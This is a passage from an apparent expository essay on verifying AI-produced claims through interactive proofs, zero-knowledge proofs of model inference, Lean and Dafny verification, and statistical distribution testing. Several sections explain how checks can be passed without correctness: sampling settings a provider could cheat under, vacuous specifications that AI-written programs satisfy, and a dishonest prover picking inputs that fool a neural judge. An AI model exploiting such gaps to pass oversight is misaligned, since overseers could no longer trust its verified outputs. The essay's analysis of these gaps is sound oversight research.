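The verifier in this example asked the inspector about the point $(6,0)$, which is not a combination of alarms and generators. Chen and colleagues allow such queries by defining access to a low-degree oracle to mean that both parties may query its polynomial at any field point. Aaronson and Wigderson gave their verifier the same access to an extension. This access matters more than the low-degree requirement, since every table of yes/no answers has a multilinear extension, whose degree is at most the number of input bits.

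The convention is realistic for a database. A trusted host could answer the verifier's one question, since it can compute any value of the data's extension in one pass through the entries. The prover needs many more values, up to $S\cdot d$, because it has to construct the whole answer polynomial.

For a person's judgments, somebody would first have to find the polynomial. Suppose a degree-2 polynomial in 100 yes-or-no features of a clause exactly matched a lawyer's verdict on it. The polynomial would have 5,051 coefficients, which 5,051 well-chosen judgments would determine. The verifier could then compute any value of the polynomial without the lawyer and use the ordinary sumcheck protocol.

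A polynomial of degree 10 would have about 19 trillion coefficients. A rule that requires ten conditions to all hold has degree 10, and legal judgments often combine more than ten conditions. Nobody appears to have shown that human judgments have low degree in any natural set of features, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that they do.

They present the protocol as a step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, and leave a wider class of learnable oracles as an open problem. The difficulty is that a learned model is usually right about most questions of the kind it was trained on, while the protocol needs the polynomial to be right about every question in the computation, including any that a dishonest prover helped choose.

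### Judges who sign their answers

Goldwasser and Kalai don't need robustness or a polynomial if the oracle digitally signs each question together with its answer. The prover shows that every answer in the computation has a valid signature, and it would have to forge a signature to change an answer. Anyone with the oracle's public key can check the proof without querying the oracle.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, use signatures to keep the evidence secret as well. In one of their examples, an employer wants to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights, which depends on a physician's reading of confidential medical records. In another, a company claims that a secret molecule has passed its laboratory tests, and a verifier could not repeat a test without learning the molecule's structure. Chiesa and colleagues prove that without signatures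 such secrecy is impossible in general, even if the verifier works as long as the prover.

The verifier now has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to protect the key. Signatures also don't reduce the number of judgments. That matters little for a laboratory that runs its tests anyway, but a lawyer would still have to read the whole contract once.

### Replacing the person with a neural network

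A neural network with known weights could also replace the judge, and a prover could then use sumcheck to prove what the network's output was.

Cryptographers have made such proofs much faster. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that a sumcheck-based proof took 88.3 seconds for an image classifier with 15 million parameters, while zkLLM needs just under 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). *Sable* is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it uses a faster graphics processor. Unlike zkLLM, *Sable* doesn't hide the weights. Its proving time for a model with 32 billion parameters works out to roughly 15 to 25 milliseconds per token.

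Checking a proof takes very little time. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves the run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and checks the proof in 0.28 seconds. But producing a proof still takes far longer than running the model. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that one system needed 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the same machine had generated in less than a tenth of a second. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that the most efficient earlier system takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a production server takes to read the prompt.

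*Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that the overhead is still too high for routine use with the largest models. An overseer who wants proofs for only a few important verdicts might accept a hundredfold overhead.

Some systems save time by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a prover that commits to all the network's intermediate values in a hash tree and opens only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a run of the 7-billion-parameter model used for comparison.

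Song's system checks a random sample of the computation and of the generated tokens. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch companies that secretly run a cheaper model, because switching models changes nearly every part of the computation. The settings would work poorly for a judge that reasons at length before its verdict, because changing one word of the reasoning might reverse the verdict.

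Song also notes that most earlier systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whose output can differ from that of the model the company runs. This is easy to fix for a judge, because the parties can agree to use the whole-number version as the judge.

None of these proofs shows that the network's answer is right. For example, the network might approve a clause that lets a supplier raise prices "in line with costs", with no upper limit, even though a lawyer might reject it. If the weights are public, a dishonest prover can run the network on thousands of drafts until it finds such a clause.

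The verifier could have a lawyer review a random sample of the network's verdicts on the actual document. If the lawyer agrees with all 59 verdicts in the sample, the verifier can be fairly confident that the network is wrong about fewer than 5% of the clauses. The protocol for robust computations uses the same check on the prover's list. The check supports the conclusion only if the conclusion would hold even with 5% of the verdicts wrong, so it is not enough for a contract that one clause can ruin.

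In all these protocols the verifier has a description of the computation, such as a program that consults an expert at certain points, but can't run it itself. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody can describe the task, as when people train an AI system to do something they can't do themselves. A law firm can write down a procedure for reviewing a contract clause by clause, but nobody has a comparable procedure for deciding whether a proposed research programme will produce useful results. Without such a procedure, the prover would have no list of questions and answers to commit to.

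## How far can claims about code and mathematics be encoded?

Suppose a company replaces its sorting routine with one an AI wrote. It may want to know that the routine sorted yesterday's customer list correctly, that it sorts every possible list correctly, or that it does what its users want. A prover can encode the claim about yesterday's list completely, because the program exactly describes every step. It can encode the claim about every list once there is a formal specification and a proof that a machine can check, but nobody knows how to encode the claim about what users want.

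### What a program did on one input

Proof systems for ordinary software usually start from an execution trace, a table with one row for each step the computer took. Here is the trace of a routine that sorts three numbers by comparing neighbours and swapping them if they are in the wrong order:

| Step | Positions compared | Before | Swap bit | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first and second | 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 3, 2 |
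| 2 | second and third | 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | first and second | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 |

A few polynomial equations express the rule for a step. If the step compares $x$ with $y$, has swap bit $s$ and leaves $x'$ and $y'$ in their places, then

$$s(1-s)=0,\qquad x'=x+s(y-x),\qquad y'=y+s(x-y).$$

The first equation forces $s$ to be 0 or 1, and the other two either keep the numbers in place or swap them. The step must also end with $x'\le y'$, which is harder to express because a finite field has no natural order. If all the numbers are between 0 and 3, the prover can add two more bits to the row and show that $y'-x'=b_0+2b_1$. Modulo 101, a pair in the wrong order has a difference of 98, 99 or 100, which two bits can't produce.

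A false trace may break these equations in only one row, so the prover turns each column into a polynomial in the step number $t$. The swap bits 1, 1, 0 become $S(t)=1-\tfrac12(t-1)(t-2)$. Since every swap bit is 0 or 1, $S(t)(1-S(t))$ is zero at steps 1, 2 and 3, so it must be a multiple of $(t-1)(t-2)(t-3)$:

$$S(t)\bigl(1-S(t)\bigr)=(t-1)(t-2)(t-3)\cdot\left(-\frac{t}{4}\right).$$

The prover commits to $S$ and to the quotient $-t/4$ and proves that both have low degree. The verifier then compares the two sides at a random point. If a dishonest prover used 2 as the last swap bit, the left side would not be zero at $t=3$, so the two sides would agree at no more than 4 of the 101 points, whatever quotient the prover chose. For a trace of a billion steps over the field of $2^{61}-1$ elements, the chance of missing one bad swap bit is less than one in a billion.

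SP1, a commercial proof system, encodes all of a processor's instructions, so it can prove a run of any program compiled for that processor. *SP1 Lean* describes how each instruction becomes rows of arithmetic constraints, with a separate table for each operation, such as addition or comparison. The project also proves in Lean that any row satisfying the constraints contains the right result. According to the Ethereum Foundation, the project still assumes that the tables fit together correctly and that memory stays consistent.

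As with neural networks, even a perfect encoding proves only what the program did. Google used such a proof to show that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, without publishing the algorithm. *microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the security firm Trail of Bits exploited bugs in the program Google had encoded. Trail of Bits produced a valid proof that it knew an even better algorithm, although it had no such algorithm. The proof was valid because the program had accepted Trail of Bits' input, but the program did not test quantum algorithms correctly.

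### What a program does on every input

The claim that a routine sorts every list needs an exact definition of sorting. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) gives one in the language of Rocq, which is a proof assistant like Lean. A routine $f$ is a sorting algorithm if, for every list $l$,

$$f(l)\text{ is in increasing order}\quad\text{and}\quad f(l)\text{ is a permutation of }l.$$

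The second condition requires the output to have the same items as the input, each the same number of times. It is easy to forget, because nobody who asks for a sorted list expects items to disappear. Without it, a routine that always returns the empty list meets the specification, and a proof assistant will accept a proof that it does. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, inspected a random sample of the AI-translated specifications in their benchmark and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. Either the translation had lost part of the meaning, or the original specification was incomplete.

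For a single output, the same-items condition has a neat polynomial form. Two lists $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and $b_1,\dots,b_n$ contain the same items exactly when

$$(X-a_1)\cdots(X-a_n)=(X-b_1)\cdots(X-b_n)$$

as polynomials. If a routine turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 3, the two products agree only at $X=1$ and $X=3$, so a random point modulo 101 reveals the error 99 times out of 101.

No finite number of execution traces covers every list, so a claim about all lists needs a proof, usually by induction. But once someone has written the proof in Lean, the claim that Lean's checker accepts it is about one run of one program, which a prover can encode like any other run.

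Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built a system called zkPi that does this in zero knowledge, which means that the verifier learns that a valid Lean proof exists but doesn't see it. The owner of a secret program could use it to show that the program is safe. The system handles only part of Lean's logic, so Wang and colleagues ran a complete Lean checker inside SP1 instead. Their largest example was the theorem that $n+m=m+n$:

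| | Size of proof | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lean proof | 61 KB | – | 2.6 milliseconds |
| Encoded, not secret | 5.6 MB | 120 seconds | 135 milliseconds |
| Encoded, zero knowledge | 4 KB | 957 seconds | 276 milliseconds |

Checking the secret version of a proof takes about a hundred times as long as checking the original with Lean. But the secret version's size and checking time were nearly the same for all three theorems Wang and colleagues tried, so encoding would save the verifier time on a long enough proof. *Proof verification by polynomial Fingerprinting* (2025) suggests encoding the mathematical proof directly, since systems like SP1 do unnecessary work by encoding everything the processor does.

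A proof assistant doesn't need an error-amplifying encoding, because it checks every line. If one step in ten million is false, it rejects the proof, so its soundness error is zero unless the checker has a bug. The only benefits of encoding the proof are brevity and, if needed, secrecy. Spot-checks are useful when reading takes a lot of time, as it does for a lawyer, but Lean can check every line very quickly.

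### What people read of a 17-million-line proof

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge wrote it with Claude, as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that one independent checker took about 28 minutes to check the complete proof. Even without secrecy, Wang and colleagues needed about 46,000 times as long to encode their largest example as Lean needed to check it. At that ratio, encoding the Riemann proof would take roughly two and a half years of computing and would save each reader less than half an hour.

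Checkers can have bugs, though. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann library. Several other checkers, written in different programming languages, therefore also checked the Riemann proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

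The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four criteria for accepting the result. Computers could settle three of them: the library compiles, it proves the intended formal statement, and the proof is valid. The remaining criterion is that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, and for that somebody has to read it. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two of the library's 175,187 files contain the whole claim. In Mathlib, the community's shared library, the statement amounts to

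$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\ne 1,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line of Lean, but the meaning of that line depends on the definition of $\zeta$. The best-known definition, the infinite sum $1+1/2^s+1/3^s+\cdots$, converges only when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, and the hypothesis is about zeros outside that region. Every function in Lean must have a value for every input, and Mathlib assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum that doesn't converge. If $\zeta$ were defined as the sum, $s=0.3$ would count as a zero whose real part isn't $1/2$, and the formal statement would be false merely because of Mathlib's convention.

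*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. After Alpöge's release, the community copied the statement into a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the library proves exactly that statement.

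Most theorems don't come with a formal statement that experts have already vetted. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), AI agents wrote a Lean proof of a theorem about provers who share quantum entanglement. The project's team and one of the mathematicians behind the original theorem then read the formal statement and traced every definition in it back to Lean's basic notions. They checked for extra assumptions or a weakened conclusion, which Lean could not have detected.

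### When Lean accepts the wrong statement

The encodings amplify errors in a proof but not errors in the formal statement, because they start from that statement. If a translator drops one condition, the result may be a valid proof of a different claim.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI systems made errors when translating 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. A translation passed if it compiled, meaning Lean found it well formed, and if two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for having the same meaning as the original. An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could revise its translations in response to Lean's error messages, got 87.2% of the statements to compile, but only 57.7% passed. Three people reviewed the 67 translations that compiled but did not pass, and the majority confirmed 54 as errors, so more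 than a quarter of the translations that compiled had the wrong meaning.

One of the errors involved the claim that a set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib assigns the "inverse" 0 to a matrix without one, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets all the conditions in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity.

Lean's error messages helped the agent, but they also led to more of these mistakes. When the agent had no other tools, the messages raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203 and the number that passed from 45 to 127, but the number that compiled without passing also rose from 9 to 76.

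Other studies have found such errors. In a pilot for *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. The paper warns about translations that reverse the order of "for every" and "there is". For example, a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum, which means that there is an $x$ with $f(y)\le f(x)$ for every $y$. If the translation states only that for every $y$ there is such an $x$, the claim is trivial, because $x$ can be $y$ itself. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which 60.7% of well-formed Lean statements failed a check of their meaning.

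The newest models do much better. In a single attempt, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of Zhang and colleagues' statements, respectively. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted translations of 83% of the statements from each model. Two AI reviewers examined the 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 rejected, and found real errors in only 4. One reviewer was Opus 5.5, so it was grading its own work. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the overall error rate is unknown.

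As errors become rarer, they get harder to find with an imperfect judge. Suppose the judge is wrong about 10% of good translations and 10% of bad ones. If 30% of the translations are bad, 79% of its rejections are correct, but if only 1% are bad, that falls to 8%. Human judges are imperfect too. On a set of rejected translations, pairs of reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time.

A translator that corrects mistakes is especially dangerous for a verifier. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix. A faithful translation would not compile, so the system revised it until it did, which corrected the slip. If a prover's false claims go through a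 translator like this, the verifier may end up with a valid proof of a true statement that the prover never made.

### Verified code from plain-language requests

Programmers have the same problem when they ask an AI for code and a proof that the code is correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran a published method with Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of 164 short programming tasks. The model wrote its code in Dafny, a language whose checker verifies that code meets the conditions attached to it. The checker accepted 99.1% of the results.

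However, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no condition on their output. Dafny had checked, for instance, that these programs terminate, but not that their answers are right. Another 1.9% had a condition that referred to a separate specification. The remaining 3.4% had some other condition, which may or may not have been meaningful.

Vempaty and colleagues' method rejects any program without a reference to a specification, yet 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. The most likely explanation is that their specifications didn't match the tasks, though a faulty compiler or test could also be the cause. In one illustration from the paper, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification accepts any non-negative number, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

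Until recently the proof was the hardest part. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,006 problems from programming competitions and added a specification and a proof for each. In May 2026 the best model tested wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems, an adequate specification for 57.2% and a valid proof for only 13.8%. By October Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems that *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derived from the benchmark, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. Opus started from specifications written by experts, though, so cheap proofs don't make it easier to write a correct specification.

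People get specifications wrong too. Xie and colleagues tested their draft specifications against deliberately wrong outputs, and 60 drafts accepted some of those outputs. One draft, for a program that had to return the first and last positions of a number in a list, accepted −9 and −8. Reading a specification is usually much less work than reading the proof, but some specifications in this benchmark are as long as 220 lines.

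Testing a specification on outputs can miss faults in its conditions on inputs. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, constructed a specification that accepted every correct test output and rejected every incorrect one. But it applied to none of the inputs the program was supposed to handle, so any program would have satisfied it on those inputs.

Proofs aren't yet a reliable way to measure a specification's quality either. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, counted a specification as good only if an AI could prove that it accepts the right outputs and could not prove that it accepts any of the wrong ones. The best model succeeded on 28% of 164 tasks. But the best AI prover could confirm all the right outputs for only 30% of expert-written specifications, so the low score may reflect the prover more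 than the specifications.

### Models that prove their own answers

If a formal verifier already exists, one can train a model to satisfy it. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum call such a model self-proving in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). The model gives an answer and then uses an interactive proof to convince a fixed verifier that the answer is right. Training can only make this likely for typical inputs, but soundness holds for every input because it depends on the verifier's procedure and not on training.

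Amit and colleagues tried this on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. To prove it, the model also gives two whole numbers, here −1 and 3, such that

$$(-1)\times 84+3\times 30=6.$$

The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide the left side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger. The verifier therefore never accepts a wrong answer. If a model answered 3, which divides both numbers, no pair of whole numbers would make the equation work, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. The answer 12 fails because it doesn't divide 30.

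A small language model with 6.3 million parameters was trained on numbers up to 10,000. After learning from examples of accepted proofs, it gave a correct answer with a valid proof 60.3% of the time. Further training that rewarded it whenever the verifier accepted raised this to 78.3%. Training on examples that also showed the intermediate steps of the calculation worked best, at 96%. Nearly all the answers were correct in every version, so the verifier rejected many correct answers because their proofs were invalid.

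*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. The agent plays Merlin and submits a Lean proof, a Dafny program or a standard certificate that no assignment satisfies a given formula. Arthur runs the checker for that format.

### A request without a specification

Now suppose the company asks for a routine that will "rank applicants sensibly". The sorting specification still applies in part, since the output must contain the same applicants as the input, with their scores in order. The company could also define the score as two points for each year of experience plus the result of a test. A prover could then show that the routine follows this formula for every list of applicants. But a routine that follows a foolish formula could be proved correct in the same way, and the code doesn't contain the measurements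 needed to tell whether high scorers do the job well.

The company could instead let a hiring manager make the comparisons. The specification would then be that the manager never prefers an applicant to someone higher on the list. If each number in a list is no larger than the next, the whole list is in order, so checking 1,000 numbers takes only 999 comparisons between neighbours. Comparing neighbours may not be enough for applicants, because a manager's preferences can be circular. The manager might prefer Ana to Ben because of her experience, Ben to Carla because of his test result, and Carla to Ana because of her references. Then no ranking of the three meets the specification.

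Even if the preferences are consistent, the verifier has to ask the manager about nearly all 999 pairs of neighbours, just as it had to ask the expert about nearly all 10,000 statements. If the verifier can't assume consistency, comparing neighbours isn't enough, and there are 499,500 pairs to ask about.

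## How far can claims about science and values be encoded?

Suppose a company tests a new drug on 2,000 people at high risk of a stroke. Half take the drug and half take a placebo. Within a year, 100 people in the placebo group and 70 in the drug group have a stroke, so the company announces that its drug cuts strokes by 30%.

The trial is hypothetical, but any claim like this one has three parts: a calculation, the records that go into it, and an inference from the people in the trial to everybody else. A prover can encode the calculation completely. It can commit to the records but can't show they are true, and the inference depends on judgments that nobody has turned into rules.

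### The calculation

Give each patient a number of 11 binary digits, which leaves 48 of the 2,048 numbers unused. Let $T(i)$ be 1 if patient $i$ took the drug and $S(i)$ be 1 if patient $i$ had a stroke, with both equal to 0 for unused numbers. The company's totals are then

$$\sum_i T(i)\,S(i)=70\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_i \bigl(1-T(i)\bigr)S(i)=100.$$

The sumcheck protocol verifies each total in 11 rounds. The verifier can use the records to compute the values it needs for the last step. If the records are confidential, the company can instead commit to the extensions of $T$ and $S$ in advance and prove those values.

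The gap of 30 strokes could also be luck. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least this large would occur about 1.6% of the time. A prover can encode that calculation too. In *CoSMeTIC*, Shahid, Ramanan and colleagues (2026) encoded three standard analyses of clinical data, including a test of whether two groups' measurements follow the same distribution. Their demonstrations were small. For two simulated groups of 12 people, compiling the circuits and computing their values took about 48 minutes.

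A correct calculation can still mislead if it is one of many. A company that runs 20 independent tests on a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of finding at least one result to announce. *STAR* (Servan-Schreiber, Kraska and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that gives researchers only encrypted data. Several servers must cooperate to decrypt a test's result, and they record every test in a public log, so readers can see how many were run. But the system has to assume that the data's owner doesn't collude with the researchers, because the owner could try tests on an unencrypted copy and submit only those that work. In a company's own drug trial, the owner and the researchers may be the same people.

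### The records

The company can publish a hash of its records on the day the trial ends. *Prototype of running clinical trials in an untrustworthy environment using blockchain* describes how an auditor can use such hashes to detect later changes without opening the files. The auditor could then detect if the company moved a recorded stroke from one trial group to the other, but not if it had invented patients before publishing the hash.

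Shahid and colleagues' system also gives each participant a receipt proving that the analysis included their record. A patient whose stroke the company left out could discover the omission. But the receipts do not help detect invented patients, because they only let real patients check their own records.

False data is common in medicine. The anaesthetist John Carlisle examined more than 500 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. He found false data in 14% of them and considered 8% to be "zombie" trials with fatal flaws, according to *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*. A summary table can easily hide made-up data that is visible in the full spreadsheet. Where Carlisle could examine individual patients' data, the figures were 44% and 26%, according to *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT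 checklist)*.

*Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* recounts how several reviews that pooled the results of many trials concluded that ivermectin reduced deaths from COVID-19. Some of those trials now appear to be partly or wholly fabricated, and one trial's spreadsheet contained repeating blocks of data. Without these trials, the evidence no longer supported a clear benefit. The reviewers could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion even if they pooled the numbers correctly.

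Statistical checks catch some fabrication. If a trial assigns patients to groups at random, the groups' ages and weights should differ only by chance. According to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*, Carlisle showed in 2012 that one researcher's trials almost certainly failed this check, and the investigation that followed led to 172 retractions. A prover that knows about the check can pass it by drawing its invented patients at random from a realistic population. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* warns that published data can reveal errors and impossible values, but only an investigation can establish whether the cause was fraud or an honest mistake.

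Hospitals could digitally sign each record when they create it, but somebody would still have to check that the hospitals examined real patients.

### From the records to other patients

Records can be incomplete even if the company keeps them honestly. Suppose 60 people in the drug group moved away during the year, and nobody knows whether they had strokes. If 30 of them did, the drug group had 100 strokes too, and the benefit disappears. The company has to assume something about these people, and the records can't show whether the assumption is right.

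How convincing the result is also depends on what people believed before the trial. Suppose trials like this one give a positive result for 80% of drugs that work and 5% of drugs that don't. If one in ten such drugs works, a drug with a positive result has a 64% chance of working. If half of them work, the chance is 94%. A prover can prove the arithmetic for either starting figure, but choosing between them takes knowledge of pharmacology and of how similar drugs turned out.

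The company could list all its assumptions and claim only that the drug works if they hold. That claim can be exact, and an expert can see much more easily what to question. But the expert still has to judge each assumption and notice any that are missing, such as an assumption that the drug works in people over 80, whom the trial excluded.

### A small sample of the verifier's own

So far the verifier has seen only what the company chose to provide. It can do much better if it collects a little data itself.

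*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2018) introduced interactive proofs about an unknown probability distribution. For example, the distribution might give the chance that a randomly chosen patient carries each of $N$ possible genetic sequences of a virus. The prover knows all these probabilities, but the verifier can only draw samples, which must be independent and come from the distribution the claim is about.

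The verifier should accept if the distribution has the claimed property and reject if it is far from every distribution that does. If the distribution lacks the property but is close to one that has it, the verifier may give either answer. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

Without a prover, estimating how many sequences are in circulation, or how evenly they are spread, takes on the order of $N/\log N$ samples. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) showed that a verifier with a prover's help needs only about $\sqrt N$. If $N$ is a trillion, that is a million samples instead of tens of billions, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors.

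In the simplest protocol in Chiesa and Gur's work, the prover sends a slightly rounded list of all the probabilities. The verifier needs fewer samples because it can check by calculation alone whether the list has the claimed property. It uses samples only to test whether the list matches the actual distribution, which it can do by counting repeats.

Suppose the prover claims that a million sequences are all equally common, but half of them don't exist. A sample of 5,000 patients contains about 12.5 million pairs. If the claim were true, about 12.5 of these pairs would have matching sequences on average, but the verifier will find around 25. With only 100 patients, it would probably find no matches whether or not the claim was true.

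The list may be too long to send. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) gives a protocol in which the prover commits to the list with a hash tree and reveals only the entries the verifier asks for. The protocol takes four messages, and the verifier still needs only about $\sqrt N$ samples. It works for every property that a computer can approximately check in polynomial time from the full list, as long as the prover can't break the hash function. The honest prover needs about $N$ samples, so someone still has to do the large study.

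### When a handful of samples is enough

Chiesa and Gur give a short proof that a prover can't reduce the verifier's sample below about $\sqrt N$ for the claim that all sequences are equally common. The claim specifies the whole distribution, so the verifier can work out for itself everything an honest prover would say. Any protocol that used fewer samples would therefore also work without a prover, which is impossible.

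In November 2026, Canonne, Polgar and colleagues pointed out in *Verification of Statistical Properties* that even $\sqrt N$ samples can be an unrealistic demand, because a customer who wants to buy a dataset can't be expected to own a large sample of it already. But customers usually want proof that data differs from uniform noise, rather than proof that it resembles it, and they showed that the verifier needs only a constant number of samples for this claim, however large $N$ is.

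Arthur's tasting test shows why so few samples can be enough. The verifier secretly tosses a coin. On heads it sends the prover a sequence from a real patient, and on tails it sends one chosen at random from the million possibilities. The prover has to say which kind it received. A prover who knows which sequences occur in patients is right 95% of the time if there are only 100,000 of them, all equally common, but can only guess, and so is right 50% of the time, if all million are equally common.

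The coin toss has to stay secret, or the prover could always answer correctly. Chiesa and Gur proved more generally that if the verifier reveals its coin tosses, the number of samples multiplied by the length of the conversation must be at least about the number of samples needed without a prover.

Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, let the verifier draw samples from a subset it chooses. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) protects the privacy of the people in the verifier's own sample, because the verifier's messages to the prover and its final verdict could both reveal something about them.

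### Showing that no better rule exists

A company may also claim to have trained the best available model for predicting which patients will have a stroke. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, note that a proof of correct training would not be enough, because the training data could still be skewed. They ask instead whether a verifier with a few samples can check the model's quality directly.

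About 740 randomly chosen patients are enough to estimate one model's error to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. But an error of 15% might be good or bad depending on what other models could achieve, and the verifier can't try them all.

Sometimes the prover can supply a short certificate. Suppose the permitted rules have the form "patients get headaches above dose $t$", and the company says that every such rule is wrong for at least 10% of patients. It points to two groups that each make up 10% of patients: people who took less than 50 mg and had headaches, and people who took more than 50 mg and didn't. A rule with a threshold below 50 mg is wrong about everyone in the high-dose group, and any other rule is wrong about everyone in the low-dose group. The verifier only has to check the sizes of the two groups, which takes a fixed number of samples.

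If there are $d$ kinds of patient, each with its own threshold, learning a good set of thresholds takes at least on the order of $d$ samples. Verifying a proposed set takes about $\sqrt d$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, and guarantees an error of at most roughly twice the minimum. The verifier checks all the groups at once by testing whether their sizes match the prover's list. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that, in general, verifying a learned model is closely related to this kind of test. But Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class of rules for which verification needs about as many samples as learning.

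Another protocol in the same paper needs fewer expert labels and would suit a panel of doctors. The verifier collects many unlabelled cases, gets correct labels for a few, mixes them and asks the prover to label everything. It rejects if the prover gets any known label wrong, and otherwise learns a rule from the prover's labels. With 148 known labels, the learned rule's error is within ten percentage points of the best possible rule's, with 95% confidence. The number of known labels needed doesn't depend on how complicated the rules are, but the labels must be consistent so that an honest prover can reproduce them.

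Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using such protocols to check scientific studies. Their example is a study that links playing the accordion to cancer. Accordion players may be older, so the researchers have to show that no rule based on age predicts cancer better, which is again a claim that nothing better exists within some class of rules. But the class has to include the right alternatives. If accordion players also smoke more and nobody recorded smoking, the verifier can correctly confirm that accordion playing is the best predictor in the class even if smoking is the real cause.

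### Which scientific claims qualify

These protocols work without an error-amplifying encoding because the claims are about aggregates. A few unusual patients hardly affect how evenly sequences are spread or how often a model is wrong, so if the claim is far from true, the evidence against it is spread widely enough for a sample to reveal it. The verifier also draws its sample from the source, where the prover can't tamper with it. Herman and Rothblum note that verification is impossible without any access to the source.

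The claim that a drug never causes liver failure is not about an aggregate, because one case refutes it. Even if none of the 1,000 people who took the drug in the trial had liver failure, the true rate could be about 1 in 330. Claims about unique events can't be checked against new samples. Geologists studying what killed the dinosaurs can collect more rock, but they can't draw more extinctions from the same distribution. The company's records have the same problem, since nobody can go back and observe those 2,000 people again.

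A verifier could recruit new patients to check the drug's effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 7%, it would need about 1,350 people in each group, which is more than the company had. A prover can't reduce this number, because the claim specifies both rates, so the verifier could again simulate the honest prover itself.

### Is there a fact to check?

Now suppose the company claims that the health service should pay $1,000 per patient per year for the drug. Treating 1,000 people costs $1 million and prevents 30 strokes, which is about $33,000 per stroke. If the health service pays up to $50,000 per stroke prevented, we can check by calculation that the drug is within the limit, but whether $50,000 is the right limit is a question about values.

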